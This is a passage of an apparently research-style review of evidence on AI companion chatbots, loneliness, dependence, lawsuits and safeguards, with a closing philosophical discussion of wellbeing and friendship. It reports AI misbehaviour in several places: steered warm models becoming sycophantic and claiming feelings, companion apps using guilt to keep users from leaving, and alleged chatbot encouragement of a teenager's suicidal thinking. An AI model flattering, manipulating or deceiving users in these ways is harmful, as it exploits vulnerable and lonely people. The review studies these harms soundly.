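There may be a simpler explanation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. I think the meeting matters more than memory. A student who has met her partner may expect to see him again on campus, and their texts could be the start of a friendship. Kirk and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a memory of past conversations made no difference to users' social or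 emotional health.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health.

The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, though, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than twice the average effect that Masi and colleagues found for existing remedies. The result is evidence against a large benefit from Replika, but not against the smaller benefit that a typical human-run programme achieves.

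After one week, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game players, at 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale. They did so again after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Perhaps the chatbot encouraged them to seek people out. But participants were asked whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could also mean that the chatbot had left them unsatisfied.

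Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no such pattern, which is a reason to be careful with testimonials from enthusiastic users.

### Warmth as a dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how a chatbot's warmth affects people who talk to it regularly. They controlled the warmth with a steering vector. As a language model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers and transforms them in many successive layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one of those layers:

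adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies to find the vector. In each pair, one reply encouraged a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. The researchers adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

The multiplier λ (lambda) set the strength and direction of the steering. Each participant talked to a version of Llama, an openly available model from Meta, at one of five levels: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. At 1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the relationship. Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer or colder, but users can override them by asking it to change its tone. The steered model's tone hardly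 changed when the researchers asked it to.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the vector went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. So the trial compared warm, flattering chatbots with cold, blunter ones, and it can't show how much of any effect was due to flattery.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

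Their main finding relies on a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure people get from something, while wanting is the urge to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warm models (those with λ above 0) as 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the warm models and risen for the cold ones. Meanwhile, participants came to want the conversations more. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness increased with every model, but faster with the warm ones, for which it averaged 6 points higher over the month.

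Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. But people who had talked to warm models also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Both effects were strongest at a λ of about 0.5. The median chatbot released in 2025 was as warm as a model with a λ of 0.28, so commercial products may already be close to the level that produces the most attachment.

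Participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the decline was faster with the warm models. If feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, this could help explain why relief after a single chat doesn't add up to a lasting change.

After four weeks, the warm models had made no detectable difference to social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social contact. The estimated effect was 0.04 SD, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. Emotional health was also the same with warm and cold models. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

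Everyone in these comparisons talked to an AI, so if warm and cold chatbots had both relieved loneliness by 0.3 SD, the difference between them would still have been close to zero. To test whether the conversations helped at all, Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 other people who had a single conversation and answered the same questionnaires roughly a month later. The participants who had discussed personal matters for a month were no better off emotionally than the people who had done so once.

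However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to one conversation or twenty. People who signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday may have differed from the others in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The conclusion that a month of AI conversations had no discernible benefit therefore has weaker support than the findings about warmth.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how liking and wanting changed in each person. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. This pattern was more common with the warm models, and they expressed the difference as the number of people exposed for each additional person affected:

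1 / (share affected with warm models − share affected with cold models) = 23

The shares are roughly 25% and 21%, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. A comparison between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a cold one showed one additional case for every 11 people.

The word "dependency" may suggest something more serious than the researchers measured. They classified people by whether the two trends went up or down, and each person had rated their sadness only four times. Nobody diagnosed the participants with an addiction, and a month was too short to show whether any would develop one.

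*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI users with other AI users. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the four-week trial with 981 participants. Early reports that voice conversations relieve loneliness more than text came from this trial, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of either the assigned voice or the assigned topic.

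Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is therefore no stronger evidence than a correlation from an observational study.

### Starting to confide in AI, or giving it up

Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, came closest to testing whether a lonely person would be better off with a chatbot than without one. They asked a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 people, and that those in the AI group ate more meals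 alone and spent less time with friends and family. They still rated the conversations as enjoyable.

This is good evidence that AI conversations can displace human company, because eating alone is less open to interpretation than feeling lonely. The harm may have been small, though, since a trial with 12,365 participants can detect a difference of only 0.05 SD.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that conversations with AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. If rumination was the cause, writing about personal problems every day might have had the same effect. A journal-writing group, like the one in Li's trial, would have helped test this.

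In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of taking AI assistants away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also had more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

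About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only around 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the trial they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. AI can therefore displace human contact even if nobody uses it as a companion, for example when someone gets a recipe from ChatGPT instead of ringing their mother.

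About 26% of the one-day group dropped out of the trial, against 14% of the 14-day group, so the people who stayed in each group may not have been comparable, although the researchers found a similar result when they adjusted for this. People in the 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, against less than $6 for the others, which may have made them readier to report a benefit. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or general wellbeing.

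At least one result is more encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who were not assigned the app. But the effect was on wellbeing, not loneliness, and an app designed to improve wellbeing is more like a therapy chatbot than like Replika.

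### Why the results differ

The trials measured different kinds of loneliness and compared AI with different things:

| Trial | Use of AI | Comparison | Loneliness among the AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion, for one session or over a week | YouTube, a stranger and other activities | Lower soon after use, about as much as with a stranger |
| Li | Supportive chatbot, two weeks | Journal or texting a classmate | No lower than with the journal; only texting a classmate helped |
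| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot, four weeks | Cold chatbot | No detectable difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Different voices and topics, four weeks | One another | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations, four weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
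| Zhao and colleagues | AI available except for one day | 14 days without AI | Higher by 0.10 SD |

De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely soon after using the chatbot. None of the trials that looked for a lasting reduction over two weeks or more found one. Both findings could be true if, for example, a woman's loneliness score falls from 60 to 50 every evening and is back at 60 the next day.

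Different comparisons explain much of the remaining disagreement. Guingrich and Graziano's participants all spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen, so their trial could show whether Replika was better than word games, but not whether it was better than lunch with a friend. In the French trial, the control group kept whatever meals and visits they normally had. A chatbot could be better than YouTube and still make people lonelier if they used it instead of seeing friends.

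### People with few others to turn to

None of the main trials recruited people because they were isolated or severely lonely. Li's students were among others who had also just arrived and wanted to make friends. Guingrich and Graziano's participants had an average age of 34, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The British and French trials recruited from the general population, where most people are not especially lonely, so a companion had little loneliness to relieve.

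An average effect across the general population could hide a worthwhile benefit, or a harm, to lonely people. If a companion reduced loneliness by 0.3 SD in the one person in six who is lonely and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.05 SD, too small for a trial like the British one to distinguish from zero. The French trial was large enough to analyse lonely people separately, since one in six of its participants would be about 2,000 people.

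It is hard to predict whether isolated people would do better or worse than the people in these trials. A widower who rarely sees anyone has little time with friends for a chatbot to displace, but he would lose a great deal if he stopped answering his niece's weekly call, his only regular contact. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on Li's study, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a trial with students can't test it.

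The evidence on older people is much thinner. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and loneliness reportedly declined. The pilot shows that many older people are willing to take part, but Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group, so some of the decline may be improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, as with the friendship course for women over 55.

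### A trial that could settle the question

The foundation's proposed companionship trial would test the right people for long enough, but it needs a third group that gets neither the companion nor the phone calls. Without one, if loneliness fell equally in the other two groups, nobody could tell whether both remedies had worked or neither had. The third group could have the companion after the year-long trial.

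The team should recruit people who are lonely as well as isolated, and enough of them to detect a modest effect. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's loneliness scores at the start and end. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is 0.2 and r is 0.7, each group needs about 200 people. Three groups would need 600 people, or 800 if a quarter drop out because of illness, death or loss of interest. The foundation's $2 million would allow $2,500 for each of the 800.

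Showing that the companion is as good as the phone call would take far more people, about 630 in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than 0.1 SD if the two were equally good. The team may not need to show this, because a companion that clearly reduced loneliness compared with life as usual could be worth offering to people whom no volunteer can reach, even if the phone calls worked better.

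Every few months, interviewers who don't know which group each participant is in should ask about lasting loneliness and life satisfaction. For one week in each period, participants could rate at random times of day how lonely they feel, to show whether relief after a chat lasts until the next morning. The team should also count visits and phone calls to find out whether the companion is displacing them.

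An update could alter the treatment halfway through, as OpenAI's April 2025 update would have done, so the team would have to keep the same version of the chatbot throughout the year, or at least record every change. Some of the British participants were sad to lose a chatbot after only four weeks, so the team should let people keep the companion at the end if they want to.

Finally, the team should record how many people decline to take part and why. If nine out of ten lonely people over 75 refuse because they might be given a chatbot, even an excellent result would apply to only a small part of the group the foundation wants to help.

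## Longer use, dependence and harm to vulnerable users

The randomised trials avoided the problem that lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions, but they lasted only a few weeks and could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in 10,000. To study longer use and rarer harms, researchers have to observe people who chose to use AI companions and estimate how those people would have fared without them.

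### Surveys at a single moment

The most favourable survey comes from Japan. Chiba University's *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) reports on 14,721 adults surveyed in January 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, users of companion apps rated their life satisfaction and happiness 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than people who used no AI, and their sense of purpose nearly half a point higher. People who used AI for practical tasks showed no clear difference. The link between companions and wellbeing was stronger among lonelier people.

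However, fewer than 300 participants used a companion app, and the margin of error for the life satisfaction result extended almost to zero. Raymond (2026), in *AIコンパニオン利用者は幸福感が高い傾向 孤独な人ほど効果大か*, notes that happier people may be more willing to use these apps. The survey may also have missed people who confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. The link was strongest for those who came to the app mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also had lower wellbeing, but heavy users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to do well.

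These results can both be right. The Japanese researchers compared users with non-users, while the Stanford researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones. People who chat weekly could be slightly more satisfied with their lives than non-users, while those who chat three hours a day could be less satisfied than lighter users. But neither survey can show whether the chatbot caused the difference.

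How people use a companion may also matter more than how much they use it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were more informative. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users in the closer groups felt much more cared for in the relationship, but general loneliness differed little between the groups.

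### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or heavier chatbot use came first. If loneliness drives people to chatbots, a rise in loneliness in January should precede heavier use in May. If chatbots make people lonelier, the heavier use should come first.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Using a single question about emotional isolation, they found evidence that people who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, and that people who used them more later felt more isolated.

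When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they found evidence only that feeling less connected led to more chatbot use. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that chatbots might affect how isolated people feel before they affect people's more stable view of their social lives. That is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance, since it depended on one question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

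Even a clear order of events would not prove causation. Suppose a man's depression starts to worsen in January. He loses patience with his friends and talks to a chatbot instead, and by May he feels cut off from everyone. The depression could have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the researchers asked about major events such as breakups and house moves. A gradual decline like this man's would be harder to detect. Also, only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

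### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, the Stanford team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they did so for companionship, and how readily they confided in them. They measured wellbeing by averaging six answers, including ones about loneliness and life satisfaction.

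People who used the chatbots more at the start did not have significantly lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing and later use. But early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing. The researchers multiplied these two associations to estimate an indirect effect, which was −0.03 SD for intensity and −0.02 SD for both companionship and confiding. For someone whose initial use was one SD above average, an effect of −0.03 SD would lower wellbeing by roughly 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, which is too small a change for anyone to notice in their own life.

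Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots displaced time with people. At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The first number links intensity of use to time with people, and the second links time with people to wellbeing, both in standard deviations. Reduced contact with people accounts for only about a quarter of the total association between intensity and wellbeing in these estimates, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it mainly explains the lower wellbeing of heavy users. After they allowed for time with people, an association of −0.06 between intensity and wellbeing remained. It was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

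The larger problem is that later use, time with people and later wellbeing were all measured in the same questionnaire. If a widow's friends stopped inviting her out, she might become unhappier and start talking to a chatbot more. Her answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot had replaced her friends. The researchers tried to check this by simulating people's use between the two surveys as a blend of their first and second answers, but this can't show what happened in between. The link with lower wellbeing remained, though it weakened as they gave the first answers more weight.

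About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, largely because they had left the online panel that recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but could not adjust for reasons they had not recorded. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but comparing these raw averages is misleading because the second comes from a smaller group that was less happy to begin with.

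The study is more informative about whether the habit lasts. People who used the service intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later, and they used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. So someone can start out of curiosity and become attached. But 108 of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots.

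### Replika users before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for changes in what people wrote on Reddit. They identified Replika users from phrases such as "my Replika", and treated each user's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They matched 1,984 of these users with people in three comparison groups who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. One group had posted in forums about assistants such as ChatGPT, another in those about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third had not posted about AI assistants.

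The researchers compared the year before the first post with the year after:

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. A program classified each post by its wording. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

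The result for loneliness may be misleading, because the matching could have produced it. In the researchers' figures, expressions of loneliness changed little among Replika users but fell substantially in all three comparison groups. The researchers had to match each lonely Replika user with someone who had also sounded lonely that year. Some of those people would have been having an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway, while the Replika user might have been lonely for longer-lasting reasons. This explanation works less well for suicidal thoughts, because Replika users expressed these more often than before.

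Another explanation is that some users were losing a companion. In February 2023, near the start of the study period, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic roleplay, and Yuan and colleagues note that this caused widespread distress. Some people may have posted in a Replika forum for the first time because they were upset about the change. Their posts would then reflect the effects of altering a companion as well as the effects of using one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causality.

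They also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One young woman said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. By contrast, a widowed man who had run out of things to say to a friend asked a chatbot character who resembled her what he might talk about. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment that supports this second use. People who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go on to have it than people who used the AI for something unrelated. Whether a companion displaces other people may therefore depend on whether it helps users reconnect with them.

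### Attachment and the exit

Dependence suggests that someone can't easily stop using a chatbot, or continues even though the habit is doing harm, so a person who talks to one every day for a year is not necessarily dependent on it. Randomised evidence on dependence is limited to about a month. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation they assigned, while Kirk and colleagues found early signs of dependence more often with warm models.

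In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small changes in how it counts them could change the figures considerably. The estimate also depends on how the company distinguishes heightened attachment from healthy fondness.

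Some companies make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

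This is much better evidence of manipulation than a link between heavy use and loneliness, because the researchers randomly assigned the farewells. But the experiments measured only what people did in the next few minutes, so they don't show that users become dependent. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

Attachment becomes most visible when a company withdraws a model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users objected, some of them describing the loss of a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. When it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. Some of them simply preferred the older model for writing or other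 work. Still, the reversal in August shows that users' attachment can influence whether a company keeps a model running, a safety concern that Kirk and colleagues had raised.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations come from families whose children died by suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he became intensely attached to a Character.AI character and withdrew from his ordinary life. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The settlements came before any trial, so no court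 decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16, sued OpenAI in California that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the company's terms. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and the others alleged delusions or other serious psychological harm. At the beginning of 2026, no jury had yet decided such a case against OpenAI.

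Many more people talk to ChatGPT during a crisis. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, again about 1.2 million people, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups may overlap. These figures show how many people a bad answer might affect, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused the crises. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many users in danger even if it caused no harm.

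### What a case can establish

A transcript can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot told a suicidal teenager to hide his distress from his mother, its maker should fix that fault, even if nobody can determine how much the advice contributed to his death. Doctors similarly treat reports of rare drug reactions as reasons to investigate, and sometimes to act, before anyone has measured the risk.

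A transcript can't show whether a person who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot, or how common such cases are. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the WHO. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. If their risk were average, roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have discussed their distress with it shortly beforehand.

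If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year. Neither change would be apparent from individual cases, and only an increase would lead to lawsuits, because people whose lives were saved by a chatbot have no reason to sue. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, since nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

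The foundation's proposed trial wouldn't settle this question either. As a rule of thumb, when none of n people suffers a particular harm, the highest plausible rate of that harm is 3/n. If 200 older people used a companion for a year and none had a severe crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The companies have far more data. They could learn more by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at slightly different times, but it would be hard to justify delaying a safeguard they already had good reason to think worked.

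### Safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. New York and California now require some protections by law for companion chatbots.

OpenAI also revised its default model in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. The company reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, it judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is a substantial improvement if the tests resemble real conversations, but OpenAI set the standard and graded the answers itself.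 A 9% failure rate would be serious if it also applied to people in crisis, although OpenAI chose these test conversations because they were hard.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can deteriorate as a conversation goes on. A lonely person may talk to an AI companion for hours, so the people most attached to it could get the least protection. OpenAI later reported that its newer model held up better in long conversations, and it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

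Many of these measures are for teenagers. A ban on under-18s and parental controls don't protect an isolated woman of 80 whose children don't know she uses a chatbot. A crisis detector could respond if she wrote that she wanted to die, but it might never be triggered if she gradually stopped answering the phone. The foundation's team could watch for that in its counts of visits and calls, and arrange for a person to contact anyone who was withdrawing.

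## Whether comfort from a machine counts as wellbeing

Suppose the foundation's trial goes well, and one participant is a widower of 82 who can no longer manage the stairs from his flat. He talks to the companion for an hour every evening, and his score on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale falls from 8 to 6. The researchers would call this a success. Some philosophers would reply that he is no better off, or even worse off, because nobody is at the other end of the conversation.

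### Three theories of wellbeing

According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well. A hedonist would approve of the companion if it made the widower's evenings more pleasant without making him feel worse at other times. An hour of comfort would be good for him even if it wore off by morning. His beliefs about the chatbot would matter only if they changed how he felt. He might be crushed to learn that the kind stranger he thought he was talking to was software, but if he never found out, a hedonist would not count his mistake against the companion.

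On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. If the widower wants something to talk to about the cricket after dinner, the chatbot fulfils that desire. It doesn't fulfil a desire for somebody to care whether he slept badly, even if he believes that it cares and feels satisfied. But he is no further from having somebody who cares than he was before, unless he stops looking because of it.

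Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Weijers and Munn (2022) note in *Human-AI friendship* that these lists often include friendship. If a list also includes pleasure, the widower's comfort contributes at least somewhat to his wellbeing, but he gains a friend only if a chatbot can be one. If it includes knowledge, a false belief that the chatbot loves him counts against the arrangement even if it makes him happy.

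### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick expects that we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people haven't made. If so, something matters besides how life feels from the inside.

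In a later version, from 1989, Nozick gives an example closer to the widower's case. Few parents would wish their children a happy life that depended on undetected deceptions, with a secretly unfaithful partner and friends who only pretended to admire their work. He objects to the machine because he thinks contact with reality is valuable whether or not anyone desires it, not because the machine fails to give us what we want. On this view, which is close to an objective-list theory, even a widower who didn't mind that nobody was listening would be missing something.

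But Nozick was asking whether life on the machine would be the best possible life. He set aside whether it would be better than a terrible alternative, and he accepted that its pleasures might be fine in limited doses. The widower spends one hour a day with his companion, and the alternative may be an hour of silence. Nozick gives good reasons to think that feelings aren't all that matters, but his reasons don't show that the widower's relief is worth nothing.

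### Does the comfort depend on a delusion?

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, came much closer to that conclusion. He was writing about robot pets such as AIBO, a mechanical dog that Sony advertised as a companion. He argues that a robot dog feels nothing, so people can love it as they would a real dog only if they believe, at some level, that it loves them back. Most of the comfort therefore requires a delusion. Sparrow thinks we have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that a company does wrong if it intends or foresees that its customers will deceive themselves. He compares robot pets to an experience machine that would convince bedridden grandparents they were going to dances and skiing downhill. He doesn't object to giving an elderly relative a robot as entertainment, like a television.

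Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) restates the argument in terms of desires. Most of us want to be loved and cared for, and merely believing that we are would not satisfy that desire. They concede that it is better for people to be happy than sad, other things being equal, but they think deception harms people because someone who misunderstands his situation can't get what he wants. A widower who thought he already had a devoted friend would have little reason to look for one. This seriously harms someone who could have found a friend, but it is harder to see how it harms someone who couldn't.

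The claim that comfort requires delusion is also doubtful. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, Bloom (2025) recalls opening ChatGPT after three in the morning during a bout of insomnia. He felt faintly ridiculous confiding in what he regards as a glorified autocomplete, but the conversation calmed him. Sparrow would answer that people who feel real affection for something they know to be a machine must unconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. This makes his claim very hard to test, because the affection itself counts as proof of the delusion. People cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist. In a thesis on robot friendship, Hornsby similarly distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend from users who only imagine it. She considers the first group delusional and the second to be playing a game.

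In a footnote, the Sparrows mention users who are not deceived about what the robot is, but expect their pleasure to be slight and brief, like the pleasure of an interesting view from the window. That prediction was reasonable in 2006, when they could say that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. It looks weaker now that British adults who talked to a chatbot for a month have become sadder each week to see the conversations end.

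However, one finding supports the Sparrows. De Freitas and colleagues attributed the relief their chatbot gave largely to users feeling heard. If the widower is comforted by feeling heard, and nothing in the machine understands him, his comfort does come from an illusion. But he may simply be helped by putting his day into words, which involves no illusion. An interviewer could get some idea of which is true by asking him what he thinks the chatbot makes of what he tells it.

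Designers can make the illusion less likely. Elder (2016), who worries about "false friends" for lonely patients, recommends robots that are unlikely to fool anyone. Her example is Paro, a robotic seal, since people rarely meet real seals. A realistic robot baby, by contrast, could easily confuse a geriatric patient. A fluent chatbot is more like the baby, because it writes like a friend. The warmest model in the British trial claimed to have feelings, and a chatbot's maker could at least prevent such claims.

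### Can a chatbot be a friend?

A man who has no illusions about his AI companion could still lack a friend. Weijers and Munn set out the usual argument that AI systems cannot be friends because friends must have certain feelings for each other, such as joy at the other's success, and AI systems cannot have these feelings. The Sparrows add that a friend has needs of her own. The widower's sister might ring in the middle of the cricket because her boiler has broken, and such demands help make a relationship rewarding. His AI companion needs nothing from him, and he can switch it off. If Li is right that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it, a companion that needs no support could affect his loneliness as well as how he fares on a philosopher's list of what makes a life go well.

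The philosopher John Danaher defends robot friendship in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He points out that nobody can look into a friend's mind to check that the affection is real. We judge our friends by how they behave, so if a robot behaved as well as they do, we would have no good reason to demand more of it. He thought the robots of the time fell short. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly count as friends even by Aristotle's demanding standard, on which friends share values and make each other better people.

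But we have evidence besides behaviour. The widower knows that his sister has a body and a history much like his own, so when she cries he has good reason to think she feels as he would. He may also know that developers trained the chatbot to produce replies that people rate highly. That training would explain its kind words whether or not it felt anything, so they are weaker evidence of affection than the same words from his sister. Sparrow accepts that his objection would no longer apply if a robot had a real personality, but fluent conversation doesn't establish that it has one.

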